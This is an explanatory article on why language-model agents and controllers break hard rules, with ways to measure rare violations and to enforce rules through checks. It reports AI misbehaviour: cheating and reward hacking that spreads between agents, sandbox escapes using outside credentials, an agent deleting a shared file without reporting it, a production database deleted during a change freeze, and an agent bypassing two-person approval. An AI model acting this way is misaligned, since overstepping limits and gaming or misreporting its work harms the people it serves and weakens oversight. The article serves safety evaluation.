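# Why Language Model Controllers Occasionally Break Hard Constraints, and What Can Guarantee Compliance

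## Hard constraints and language model controllers

A controller is a system, such as a thermostat, that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses the next action. A language model controller uses a large language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, to choose actions such as issuing a refund, deleting a file or moving a robot arm. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct uses of language models in control, where the model helps to design or operate the control system, from indirect uses, where it helps engineers with their research. A model that chooses every action itself is the most extreme form of direct use.

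A hard constraint is a rule that no action may break, whatever the benefit. Developers usually state such rules in the model's instructions, and models obey them most of the time. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two leading models of the time with no outside safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of episodes (complete runs of a task) and GPT-5 in 83.7%. These rates are poor for rules that control money transfers.

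### The control loop

Kamath and colleagues describe such a system as a language model, a tool runner that carries out actions, and a runtime, an ordinary program that passes text between the two. The loop begins with the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes: the developer's instructions, the rules, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The context window is the limit on the length of that text. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The runtime scans the reply for a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as "cancel reservation" with a booking number. The tool runner executes the call, which may change a database or a bank balance, and returns an output. The runtime adds the call and its output to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

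Some controllers write a program instead of a single call, and the program may take dozens of actions before the model receives new input. A robot controller writes a command, such as a target position for the gripper, and a conventional motion controller turns it into motor currents. In each case the model's text has no effect on the world until another program acts on it, and most safeguards against violations operate between those two steps.

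The choice of each token is a weighted draw. The model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the sampler converts the scores into next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores. Suppose only two continuations matter, one that opens a permitted call and one that opens a forbidden call, and the permitted one scores 5 points higher. At $T = 1$ the sampler picks the forbidden call 0.67% of the time. At $T = 2$ that rises to 7.6%, and at $T = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.005%. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the top-scoring token, so it never picks the forbidden call in this context. But the forbidden call can score higher in a different context, and then the sampler picks it every time at temperature zero.

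### An airline agent and a robot arm

Much of the evidence on rule-following comes from a simulated airline in *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Another language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 more in a simulated shop. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy permits exactly one final state of the database. They scored the agent by comparing the actual final state with that one and checking its messages for required facts. They ran the agents at temperature zero and the customer at temperature one, so the conversations and results varied from run to run. GPT-4o, the best model they tried,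 solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept both domains and added a telecom domain with 114 tasks. In this domain the customer also has tools, such as switching off airplane mode, and the agent must talk the customer through the repair. The team also reviewed the simulated customers and found errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to prevent the agent from finishing the task. Some of the tasks are faulty too. A Princeton page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems in grading or wording. Its companion, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mentions answer keys that cancelled flights the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.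 Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to all three domains. Text agents with reasoning reach about 85% in its comparison with voice agents, so the 2024 scores are out of date, but the rules are still useful for testing.

The full airline policy lets the agent cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase. After that, the agent may cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer bought insurance that covers the reason. Once the customer has flown any segment, the agent may not cancel at all. The cancellation tool checks none of these conditions, and the policy document warns the agent of this. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plans and actions against formal rules. Its worked example reduces the policy to two conditions. The agent may cancel a booking only within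 24 hours of purchase, and only if the customer has flown no part of it. Those two rules are the airline example from here on.

He and colleagues write the rule about flown trips as a formula over the record of tool calls:

$$\forall c : \text{Cancel}.\ \exists c' : \text{NoFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \ \wedge\ c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \ \wedge\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Before every cancellation $c$, a call $c'$ to the flown-status check on the same booking must have returned "true". A rule in this form is a specification, meaning that a program can decide whether a given action breaks it. The formula is slightly stricter than the English sentence, because an agent that cancels an unflown booking without checking first breaks the formula even though the sentence allows it.

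In the robot example, an arm must move a cup to a shelf without touching a nearby mug. A specification might require the distance between the mug and the nearest point of the arm or cup to stay above zero at every instant. One command can cover a second or two of motion, so the arm can hit the mug partway through even if the arm and cup are clear of it at the start and end. The robot also has to estimate the mug's position from its sensors, whereas the airline's database holds the exact time of purchase.

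### Finishing the task and keeping the rules

Both jobs also involve preferences, such as a cheap replacement flight for the customer or fast movement for the arm. A controller can trade preferences off against one another, and the usual way to treat a rule like a preference is to add a penalty for breaking it. Let $R(a)$ be the benefit of action $a$, let $V(a)$ be 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and have the controller maximise $R(a) - \lambda V(a)$. However large $\lambda$ is, the controller will choose a forbidden action if its benefit exceeds that of the best permitted action by more than $\lambda$. Under a hard constraint, the controller instead maximises $R(a)$ over only the actions with $V(a) = 0$. The airline policy contains both sorts of provision. Gold members get extra free bags, but the cancellation rules are the same for every membership tier.

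It follows that accuracy (did the task come out right?) and compliance (did the agent keep the rules on the way?) need separate scores. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent can process a return correctly without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which the policy demands. He and colleagues measured both. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails completed 64%, completed 52% without a violation, and kept the rules in 82% of episodes. Those percentages work out as follows:

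| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 26 | 6 |
| Task not completed | 15 | 3 |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls the share in the top left cell the safe success rate. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) uses a similar score but counts only committed violations, meaning forbidden actions that took effect. If the system rejects a forbidden request, the attempt is logged but does not count against the agent.

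In the table, 6 of 32 successful runs, about a fifth, included a violation. Other studies report higher shares. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report shares on τ-bench ranging from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3, with a third model in between. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which rules each study counted, since the rules differ as well as the models. He and colleagues count tool calls that break their formal specifications. Cao and colleagues also disqualify a run if the agent misstated the policy, invented a price or ignored the customer's wishes. They used a judge model to estimate whether a rule was broken, then read all 131 airline cases themselves and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of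 them, depending on the model tested. *Willful Disobedience* includes skipped confirmations and missing follow-up checks.

Some violations show up in the ordinary score. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that an ineligible cancellation corrupts the final database, so τ²-bench already marks it as a failure. A cancellation made without checking eligibility still passes if it happens to be eligible, because the final database matches the expected one.

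Robot tests can miss violations in a similar way. In the simulated benchmarks that *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits, a checker inspects the simulator's state and ends the episode at the first state it accepts. When a run gets credit without fulfilling the instruction, the paper calls this a phantom success. A checker that looked only at the cup's position would record a phantom success for an arm that had shoved the mug aside on the way.

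### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about a running system into two classes. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one that rules out some "bad thing" during the run, and a liveness property as one that requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. More exactly, when a system breaks a safety property, there is a definite moment after which nothing it does can repair the violation. "Never cancel a booking before checking that it is unflown" is a safety property, since a later check does not undo the breach. A liveness property has no such moment, because the good thing may still happen whatever has happened so far. One example, which He and colleagues give for file-editing tasks, is that the agent must read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result.

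A program that can only block actions can enforce safety properties, because there is always a last moment before the breach when it can intervene. It cannot enforce the read-back rule, because no single action breaks that rule. But real episodes end, so a checker can block the agent from declaring the task finished while a read-back is outstanding. A developer can also set a deadline, such as "within five actions", which turns the rule into a safety property.

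One weakness of rules of the form "never X" is that an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. When He and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the τ²-bench shop tasks, every rival setup kept the rules in more than 90% of episodes but completed fewer than 40% of the tasks without a violation.

### Where a check can sit

A developer who does not want to depend on the model's own judgement can enforce a rule at four points in the loop.

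| Point in the loop | Airline agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| While the model writes | Rule out tokens that would complete a cancellation call before the flown-status check | Rule out tokens that would name a target position outside the permitted area |
| On the finished output | Examine the whole cancellation plan before any of it runs | Test the planned path for contact with the mug |
| Before each action | Compare the proposed call with the record of calls so far, and block it if need be | Compare each motion command with the mug's latest position |
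| At the actuator | The booking system refuses the cancellation | The motor controller halts the arm when it comes too close to the mug |

Kamath et al. check tool calls while the model is generating them. He et al. check a plan first and then each call. Their sample plan for a cancellation looks up the booking, computes the hours since purchase and cancels if the result is 24 or less. Their verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs because the plan doesn't check whether the customer has flown. In software, the closest equivalent of an actuator is the tool itself. The airline tools of τ-bench return an error if the agent names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but they leave the agent to apply the cancellation rules. If the developer owns the booking system, the simplest remedy is probably to write the two rules into it. Later checks can use more information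 about the state of the world, but they leave less room to find another way of doing the job. Stopping late can also leave a task half done. For example, a robot arm that halts in mid-air may still be holding a cup.

A judge model can be used at several of these points, but it replaces one model's judgement with another's. Kamath and colleagues describe a τ-bench case in which an agent supervised by such a judge opened a customer's order and disclosed its details before establishing who was asking.

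### Three kinds of assurance

The strongest claim a developer can make is a deterministic guarantee that no action will violate a given specification, however the model behaves. This requires every action to go through a sound check, meaning one that never passes a violation. The system of He and colleagues recorded no violations on 207 tasks with any of four models, as expected if its check works as designed. The guarantee covers only what the specification states. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left out others. Until they corrected these errors, the system could have recorded no violations while still breaking the intended rules.

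A statistical bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, held with a stated confidence. It requires a random sample of episodes from the conditions the controller will face, and a reliable way to recognise violations. Fifty such episodes without a violation support a bound of about 6% per episode at 95% confidence, because a controller that broke a rule in 5.8% of episodes would still complete fifty without a violation about one time in twenty. The bound no longer applies if the conditions change, for instance if the developer switches to a new model or customers start trying to trick the agent.

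A clean test record means only that nobody saw a violation during testing. All three models that Cao and colleagues tested had a perfect score for protecting personal data. But the customers in those tests followed scripts that the benchmark's designers wrote and were not a random sample of airline callers, so the score doesn't measure how often the same models would leak a real caller's details.

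## Measuring rare violations

A violation rate can describe single actions or whole episodes, and in long tasks the two are far apart. Suppose every action has the same probability $p$ of breaking a hard constraint, whatever happened earlier in the episode. One action keeps the rules with probability $1-p$, two in a row with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $H$ actions of an episode with probability $(1-p)^H$. The probability of at least one violation is therefore

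$$P(\text{violation in the episode}) = 1-(1-p)^H$$

If each action has a probability $p$ = 0.1% of violating a constraint, an episode of 1,000 actions contains a violation about 63% of the time. At $p$ = 0.001%, or one action in 100,000, about 1% of such episodes contain a violation. For an episode of $H$ actions, the chance of a violation is close to $pH$ as long as $pH$ is well below 1. A developer who can accept violations in 1% of episodes can therefore find the acceptable risk per action by dividing 1% by $H$.

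The formula can also be used to estimate the risk per call from the violation rate per episode. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the airline episodes that He and colleagues ran without guardrails. If each episode had 20 tool calls, the risk would be about 1% per call. At that rate, a task ten times as long would have an 86% chance of containing a violation.

### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced a score called pass^k with τ-bench. It is the probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in coding benchmarks, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, so it rises with $k$ while pass^k falls.) If a task succeeds with probability $s$ and the runs are independent, its pass^k is $s^k$. With $c$ successes in $n$ recorded runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets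 of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Eight successes in ten runs give 80% for $k=1$ and 22% for $k=5$. To measure compliance instead of accuracy, one counts a run as a success if it contains no violation.

The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the τ-bench shop tasks. If it had had the same chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. The measured value was below 25%, which rules out the second case.

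Software engineers have a related measure that covers new tasks rather than repeats of an old one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks under an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over what users will ask for. For example, an airline agent that mishandles only the cancellation of part-flown trips will be much less reliable at an airline where one call in ten concerns such a trip than at one where one call in 10,000 does, even with the same model and rules.

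### How much a clean test proves

If the true violation rate is $p$, then $n$ independent runs will all be clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a violation to support a rate of at most one in 100,000. A single violation in the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the developer needs about 474,000 runs to support the same rate. The 207 clean tasks that He and colleagues recorded with each model would support a bound of 1.4% per episode at best, so the much stronger claim for their system depends on the design of its check.

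A run can be a single action or a whole episode. Three hundred clean episodes of 1,000 actions each contain 300,000 actions, and they support an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate per episode. Counting episodes is safer because the bound then requires independence only between episodes, not between the actions within one.

Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or ten failures per million queries. At 99.9% there are 1,000 failures per million, which is 100 times as many, although the paper describes the gap as an order of magnitude.

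### Where failures concentrate

Kim and colleagues looked for a more efficient way to measure such rates. They took nine word problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names, objects and numbers with blanks. Filling the blanks in different ways gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem $K$ times, with $K$ between 4 and 24, and the most common answer counted as its final one. To save computation, the team stored between 16 and 40 answers per problem and drew the $K$ votes from those.

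The failures clustered heavily around particular values in the problems. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of some golf balls were blue. The model correctly calculated that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions with "1" for the cups of water in a recipe ratio, where the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, and 81% of its failures in one template came from versions in which an area was 35. These are the paper's clearest examples, and some other pairings of model and template showed much weaker clustering.

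The team used this clustering to find failures faster with the cross-entropy method. The method starts by choosing all values for each blank equally often. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failed versions, then blends the new probabilities with the previous ones so that a single batch doesn't change them too much. After ten rounds, most samples are failure-prone versions. The team then drew 10% to 50% of the samples from the original uniform distribution, so that every version remained possible.

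A count of failures under this biased sampling would greatly overstate the true rate. The estimate corrects for that by giving each failure a weight:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i}{q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of versions tested, $v_i$ is 1 if the model failed on the $i$-th of them and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is the probability of that version under uniform sampling, and $q_i$ is its probability under the learned sampling. If the learned sampling picks a version 50 times as often as uniform sampling would, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure.

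For Gemini on one template with 16 votes, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. In every other setting the saving was at most about 17-fold, and in a few there was none. Savings were largest where failures were rare and tightly clustered. With 16 votes, the estimated failure rates on one template were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen. A benchmark of a few hundred questions could not detect these differences. Where a model made no errors in a million runs, the team gave an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on its failure rate. The bound for $n$ error-free runs is $5.3/n$ rather than $3/n$ because they worked at 99% confidence and split the remaining 1% between the two ends of the interval.

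The models in this study made arithmetic errors rather than breaking rules, but a developer could probably apply the method to the airline agent. The developer could use a script to vary the time since purchase, the flown segments, the membership tier and the customer's story, then check each run for violations against a specification. The method would help only if the agent's violations also cluster around particular values.

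### Independent and systematic failures

Clustering matters because the episode formula and the $3/n$ bound both assume independence. Two controllers could each have a violation rate of 0.1%, one because it has that risk on every input, and the other because it always breaks the rule on one input in 1,000 and never on the rest.

| | Every input fails once in 1,000 | One input in 1,000 always fails |
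|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rate after a majority vote of three | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| Chance that 3,000 runs on 3,000 random inputs are all clean | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that 60 runs on each of 50 random inputs are all clean | 5% | 95% |

A majority vote means asking the model for three proposals and acting on the one that at least two agree on. This makes the first controller more than 300 times safer, because two independent mistakes on the same input are very unlikely. It doesn't help the second controller, which makes the same mistake all three times. If a check blocks an action and the controller tries again, the first controller will almost certainly propose something permitted, but the second will propose the forbidden action again unless something in its context changes.

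The last row of the table matters for test design. When a developer runs 50 scenarios 60 times each and failures are systematic, the test has sampled only 50 inputs, so the $3/n$ rule gives a bound of 6% on the share of bad inputs. The rule would give a bound of 0.1% only if the 3,000 runs were independent samples.

Over long episodes, the difference between the two controllers depends on how varied the situations are. If each action responds to a fresh random input, both controllers break a rule in 63% of episodes of 1,000 actions. If the same input appears 1,000 times, the second controller breaks the rule in only 0.1% of episodes, but in those episodes it breaks it on every action.

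The models that Kim and colleagues tested are closer to the second case. If Qwen had an independent 10% chance of error on every answer, a vote of 16 would go wrong at most about 0.006% of the time. The measured rate of 0.0614% is about ten times that, so Qwen must be wrong far more than 10% of the time on some inputs. Adding votes also made the remaining failures more clustered, as expected if voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones.

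One agent's violations can also depend on another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from cheating, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A developer who measures the violation rate of agents working alone could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the same agents when they share a record of their work.

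Something similar can happen within one episode, because the model's earlier actions stay in its context. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session. They note that agents with memory or tools violate the independence assumption and need a different kind of model. For such agents, the episode formula is best used as a first estimate, and counting whole episodes is the better measurement.

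### Asking the same thing many times

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a model's behaviour varies when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Both counted unsafe answers to requests from AIR-BENCH, a collection of harmful prompts sorted by risk category. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 answers per prompt from Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model from Google. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Temperature zero removes random sampling, but the failure rate there was only about a quarter lower than at 1.0, so random sampling can't explain most of the failures at the highest temperature.

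Broadwater then compared four models on about 225 prompts. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures. With 20 to 100 answers per prompt, models with similar scores on the short test differed by up to a factor of two, and models sometimes refused a prompt on one attempt and complied on the next under identical settings.

Broadwater also concludes that short tests underestimate the failure rate. That seems to mix up two quantities. An average over a few samples is noisy, but it isn't biased downward. What a short test does underestimate is the number of prompts that can fail, and the later study separates the two clearly. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, put 5,694 prompts to two small models, first five times each and then 150 times each:

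| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall rate barely changed, but the number of failing prompts doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. As in the clean test, a prompt that fails 2% of the time will pass five samples in a row with probability $0.98^5$, or 90%, and 150 in a row with probability 5%. So these models have some failures that occur nearly every time and many that occur only occasionally.

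The hidden failures were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-sample results and used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failures in those samples. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. A tester with a limited budget could use such a ranking to decide which prompts to repeat.

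A judge model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human's on 80% of a sample of 200. Judge errors matter more as the true failure rate falls. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers at random, a prompt that never produces a failure still has a 78% chance of at least one false flag in 150 samples, so some of the newly found failures may not be real. Missed failures weaken the clean-test bound. In the same comparison, the judge caught 76% of the answers that the human marked as failures. At that detection rate, $n$ clean runs give a bound of about $3.9/n$. A specification that a program can check avoids both problems if it is written correctly.

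### Rates for current models

Frontier models of late 2026 break rules much less often than those small models, at least in the tests companies publish. Few of those tests measure hard-constraint violations specifically.

The closest measurement comes from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The rule "Never use anything from outside" is a safety property in the strict sense. But the weakened sandbox gave the model an opening that most real tasks don't, so 3.1% is the violation rate when an opening exists.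 If one in 1,000 real episodes offered a similar opening and the model behaved the same way, the rate over all episodes would be about 0.003%.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

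*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A developer could have written a hard constraint against that deletion, but other cheating, such as satisfying a test without doing the work, may break no stated rule. Cheating and constraint violations therefore overlap only in part, and their rates can differ.

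An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across them. A model would score 4% if it cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario, or if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others. Astra's score is too low for the second pattern, because even if all its cheating happened in one scenario, it would have cheated in only a fifth of the runs there.

In a third test, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. One prompt explicitly told the models to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the prompts became stricter, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four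 models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Because each model had only 23 runs per prompt, a model that never cheated in those runs could still have a true cheating rate of about 12%.

The lowest published violation rate here is for answers rather than actions. Kim and colleagues cite OpenAI's internal safety tests, in which GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time. That leaves 559 violations per million queries, about 56 times what the five-nines target allows. The airline results are more direct evidence for rules in a customer-service policy, but they are imprecise. Nine of the 50 episodes had a violation, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

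### Why incident collections give no rate

Several groups have collected reports of agents misbehaving in real use, but these collections can't establish a violation rate because they don't count the occasions on which a violation could have happened. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports, of which 622 involve destructive actions. The rate of reported destructive actions would be 0.06% if the reports came from a million episodes, and a thousand times lower if they came from a billion. Nobody knows how many episodes there were or how many destructive actions went unreported.

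The largest collection comes from Reddit posts. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent carried out its work. They sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 categories. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of the failures, and bypassing a security control made up 1.3%. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not the probability that an agent will fail in these ways. People post about what annoys them and what they notice, and they may not notice when an agent quietly switches off a safeguard.

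To check how well the posts reflect users' experience, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 regular users of agents descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had experienced. The ranking by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.031, where 1 is perfect agreement). Excessive flattery was among the most widely experienced failures, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure without prompts.

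Trends in such data are just as hard to interpret. The share of failures reported on Reddit that involved departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Models may have become better at following instructions, as the team suggests. But the share would also fall if other kinds of complaints increased, and complaints about agents that keep running without making progress did increase over the same period.

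In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI incidents into 12 types of failure. The databases draw mostly on press reports, and the researchers state that their counts describe the documented record, not how common each type is. The counts also understate that record. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over, they found 23 more that qualified, which suggests about 230 missed incidents in all.

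Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how often violations occur, because they don't give the total number of episodes. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. In another, an agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and caused an outage of about 13 hours. One such case refutes a claim that agents never do this. A developer can turn the case into a specification and test scenarios, then run enough episodes to estimate the violation rate in those scenarios.

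## Why models break rules that are in front of them

A model can break a rule that is still in its context. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a case in which a user told a coding agent "Do NOT modify any existing code", but the agent changed core configuration files and caused a boot failure. Such a violation can have four causes: random sampling, habits learned in training, a large number of rules, and pressure to reach the goal. Rules that drop out of the context during a long episode are a separate problem.

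### Random sampling

The formula for next-token probabilities, called the softmax, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because $e^{z_i/T}$ is positive for every score. An instruction such as "do not cancel flown bookings" can only change the scores. If it lowers the forbidden call's score by $\delta$ relative to the permitted call, the odds shrink by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{forbidden}}}{p_{\text{permitted}}} = e^{-\delta/T} \times (\text{the same ratio without the instruction})$$

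Suppose the temperature is 1 and, without the instruction, the forbidden call scores 2 points higher than the permitted one. The sampler then picks the forbidden call 88% of the time. An instruction that lowers the forbidden call's score by 7 points reduces this to 0.67%. A reduction of about 13.5 points brings it down to one in 100,000, but no finite reduction brings it to zero.

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%, and drops the rest. Greedy sampling (temperature zero) keeps only the top token. If the model is choosing between one permitted and one forbidden call, the results are as follows:

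| Model's probability for the forbidden call | Chance of a violation, top-p at 90% | Chance of a violation, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods remove violations that come from randomly sampling a forbidden call the model had rated unlikely. But when the model gives the forbidden call most of the probability, they make a likely violation certain.

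That second situation can account for most of the violations. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. About 23% of the answers contained the forbidden word at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. With greedy decoding, 25% did, so removing the randomness didn't help. In Broadwater's tests of Gemma, removing it reduced violations by only about a quarter.

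The evidence on sampling is causal because a tester can change the sampling settings and hold everything else fixed. A stronger model can sample forbidden tokens less often by giving them lower scores, but their probability stays above zero unless something outside the model removes them.

### Habits from training

One of Rana's questions asks for the capital of France and forbids the word "Paris". For each question, Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the forbidden word when no rule forbade it. Where this prior probability was below 20%, the model broke the rule in 5% of its answers. Where it was 80% or more, the model broke the rule in 44%. The fitted curve is

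$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the prior probability. The curve runs from 5% at $P_0=0$ to 45% at $P_0=1$. It predicts averages well, but individual questions vary widely around it. The relationship is also only correlational, because questions with a high prior probability may differ from the rest in other ways.

Under greedy sampling, the model broke the instruction on 624 questions. In 40% of these, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not by enough. In another 33% it made little difference. In the remaining 27% it raised the probability, which suggests that naming a word can prompt the model to use it. The probability also rose in 13% of the questions where the model complied, so a rise makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Rana suggests naming a category instead ("do not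 mention any cities") but leaves testing this to later work.

Rana also tested where in the model the instruction takes effect. Qwen2.5-7B processes text through 28 layers, each of which updates an internal state. Rana took the state at the point where the answer begins and replaced it, one layer at a time, with the state from a run without the instruction. Replacing it after any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing, but replacing it after the 27th raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 24 percentage points on questions where the model had complied. This is causal evidence that the instruction takes effect late, just before the model outputs a word. The evidence comes from a single small model, and larger ones may work differently.

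Reasoning before answering can help a lot with rules of this kind. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two small open models on an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using five related words. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, kept the rules on 97.4% of 194 cards with reasoning on and 72.2% with it off. Only the reasoning setting changed, so reasoning caused the improvement in this model. With reasoning on, the remaining violations were all words that shared a root with a forbidden word.

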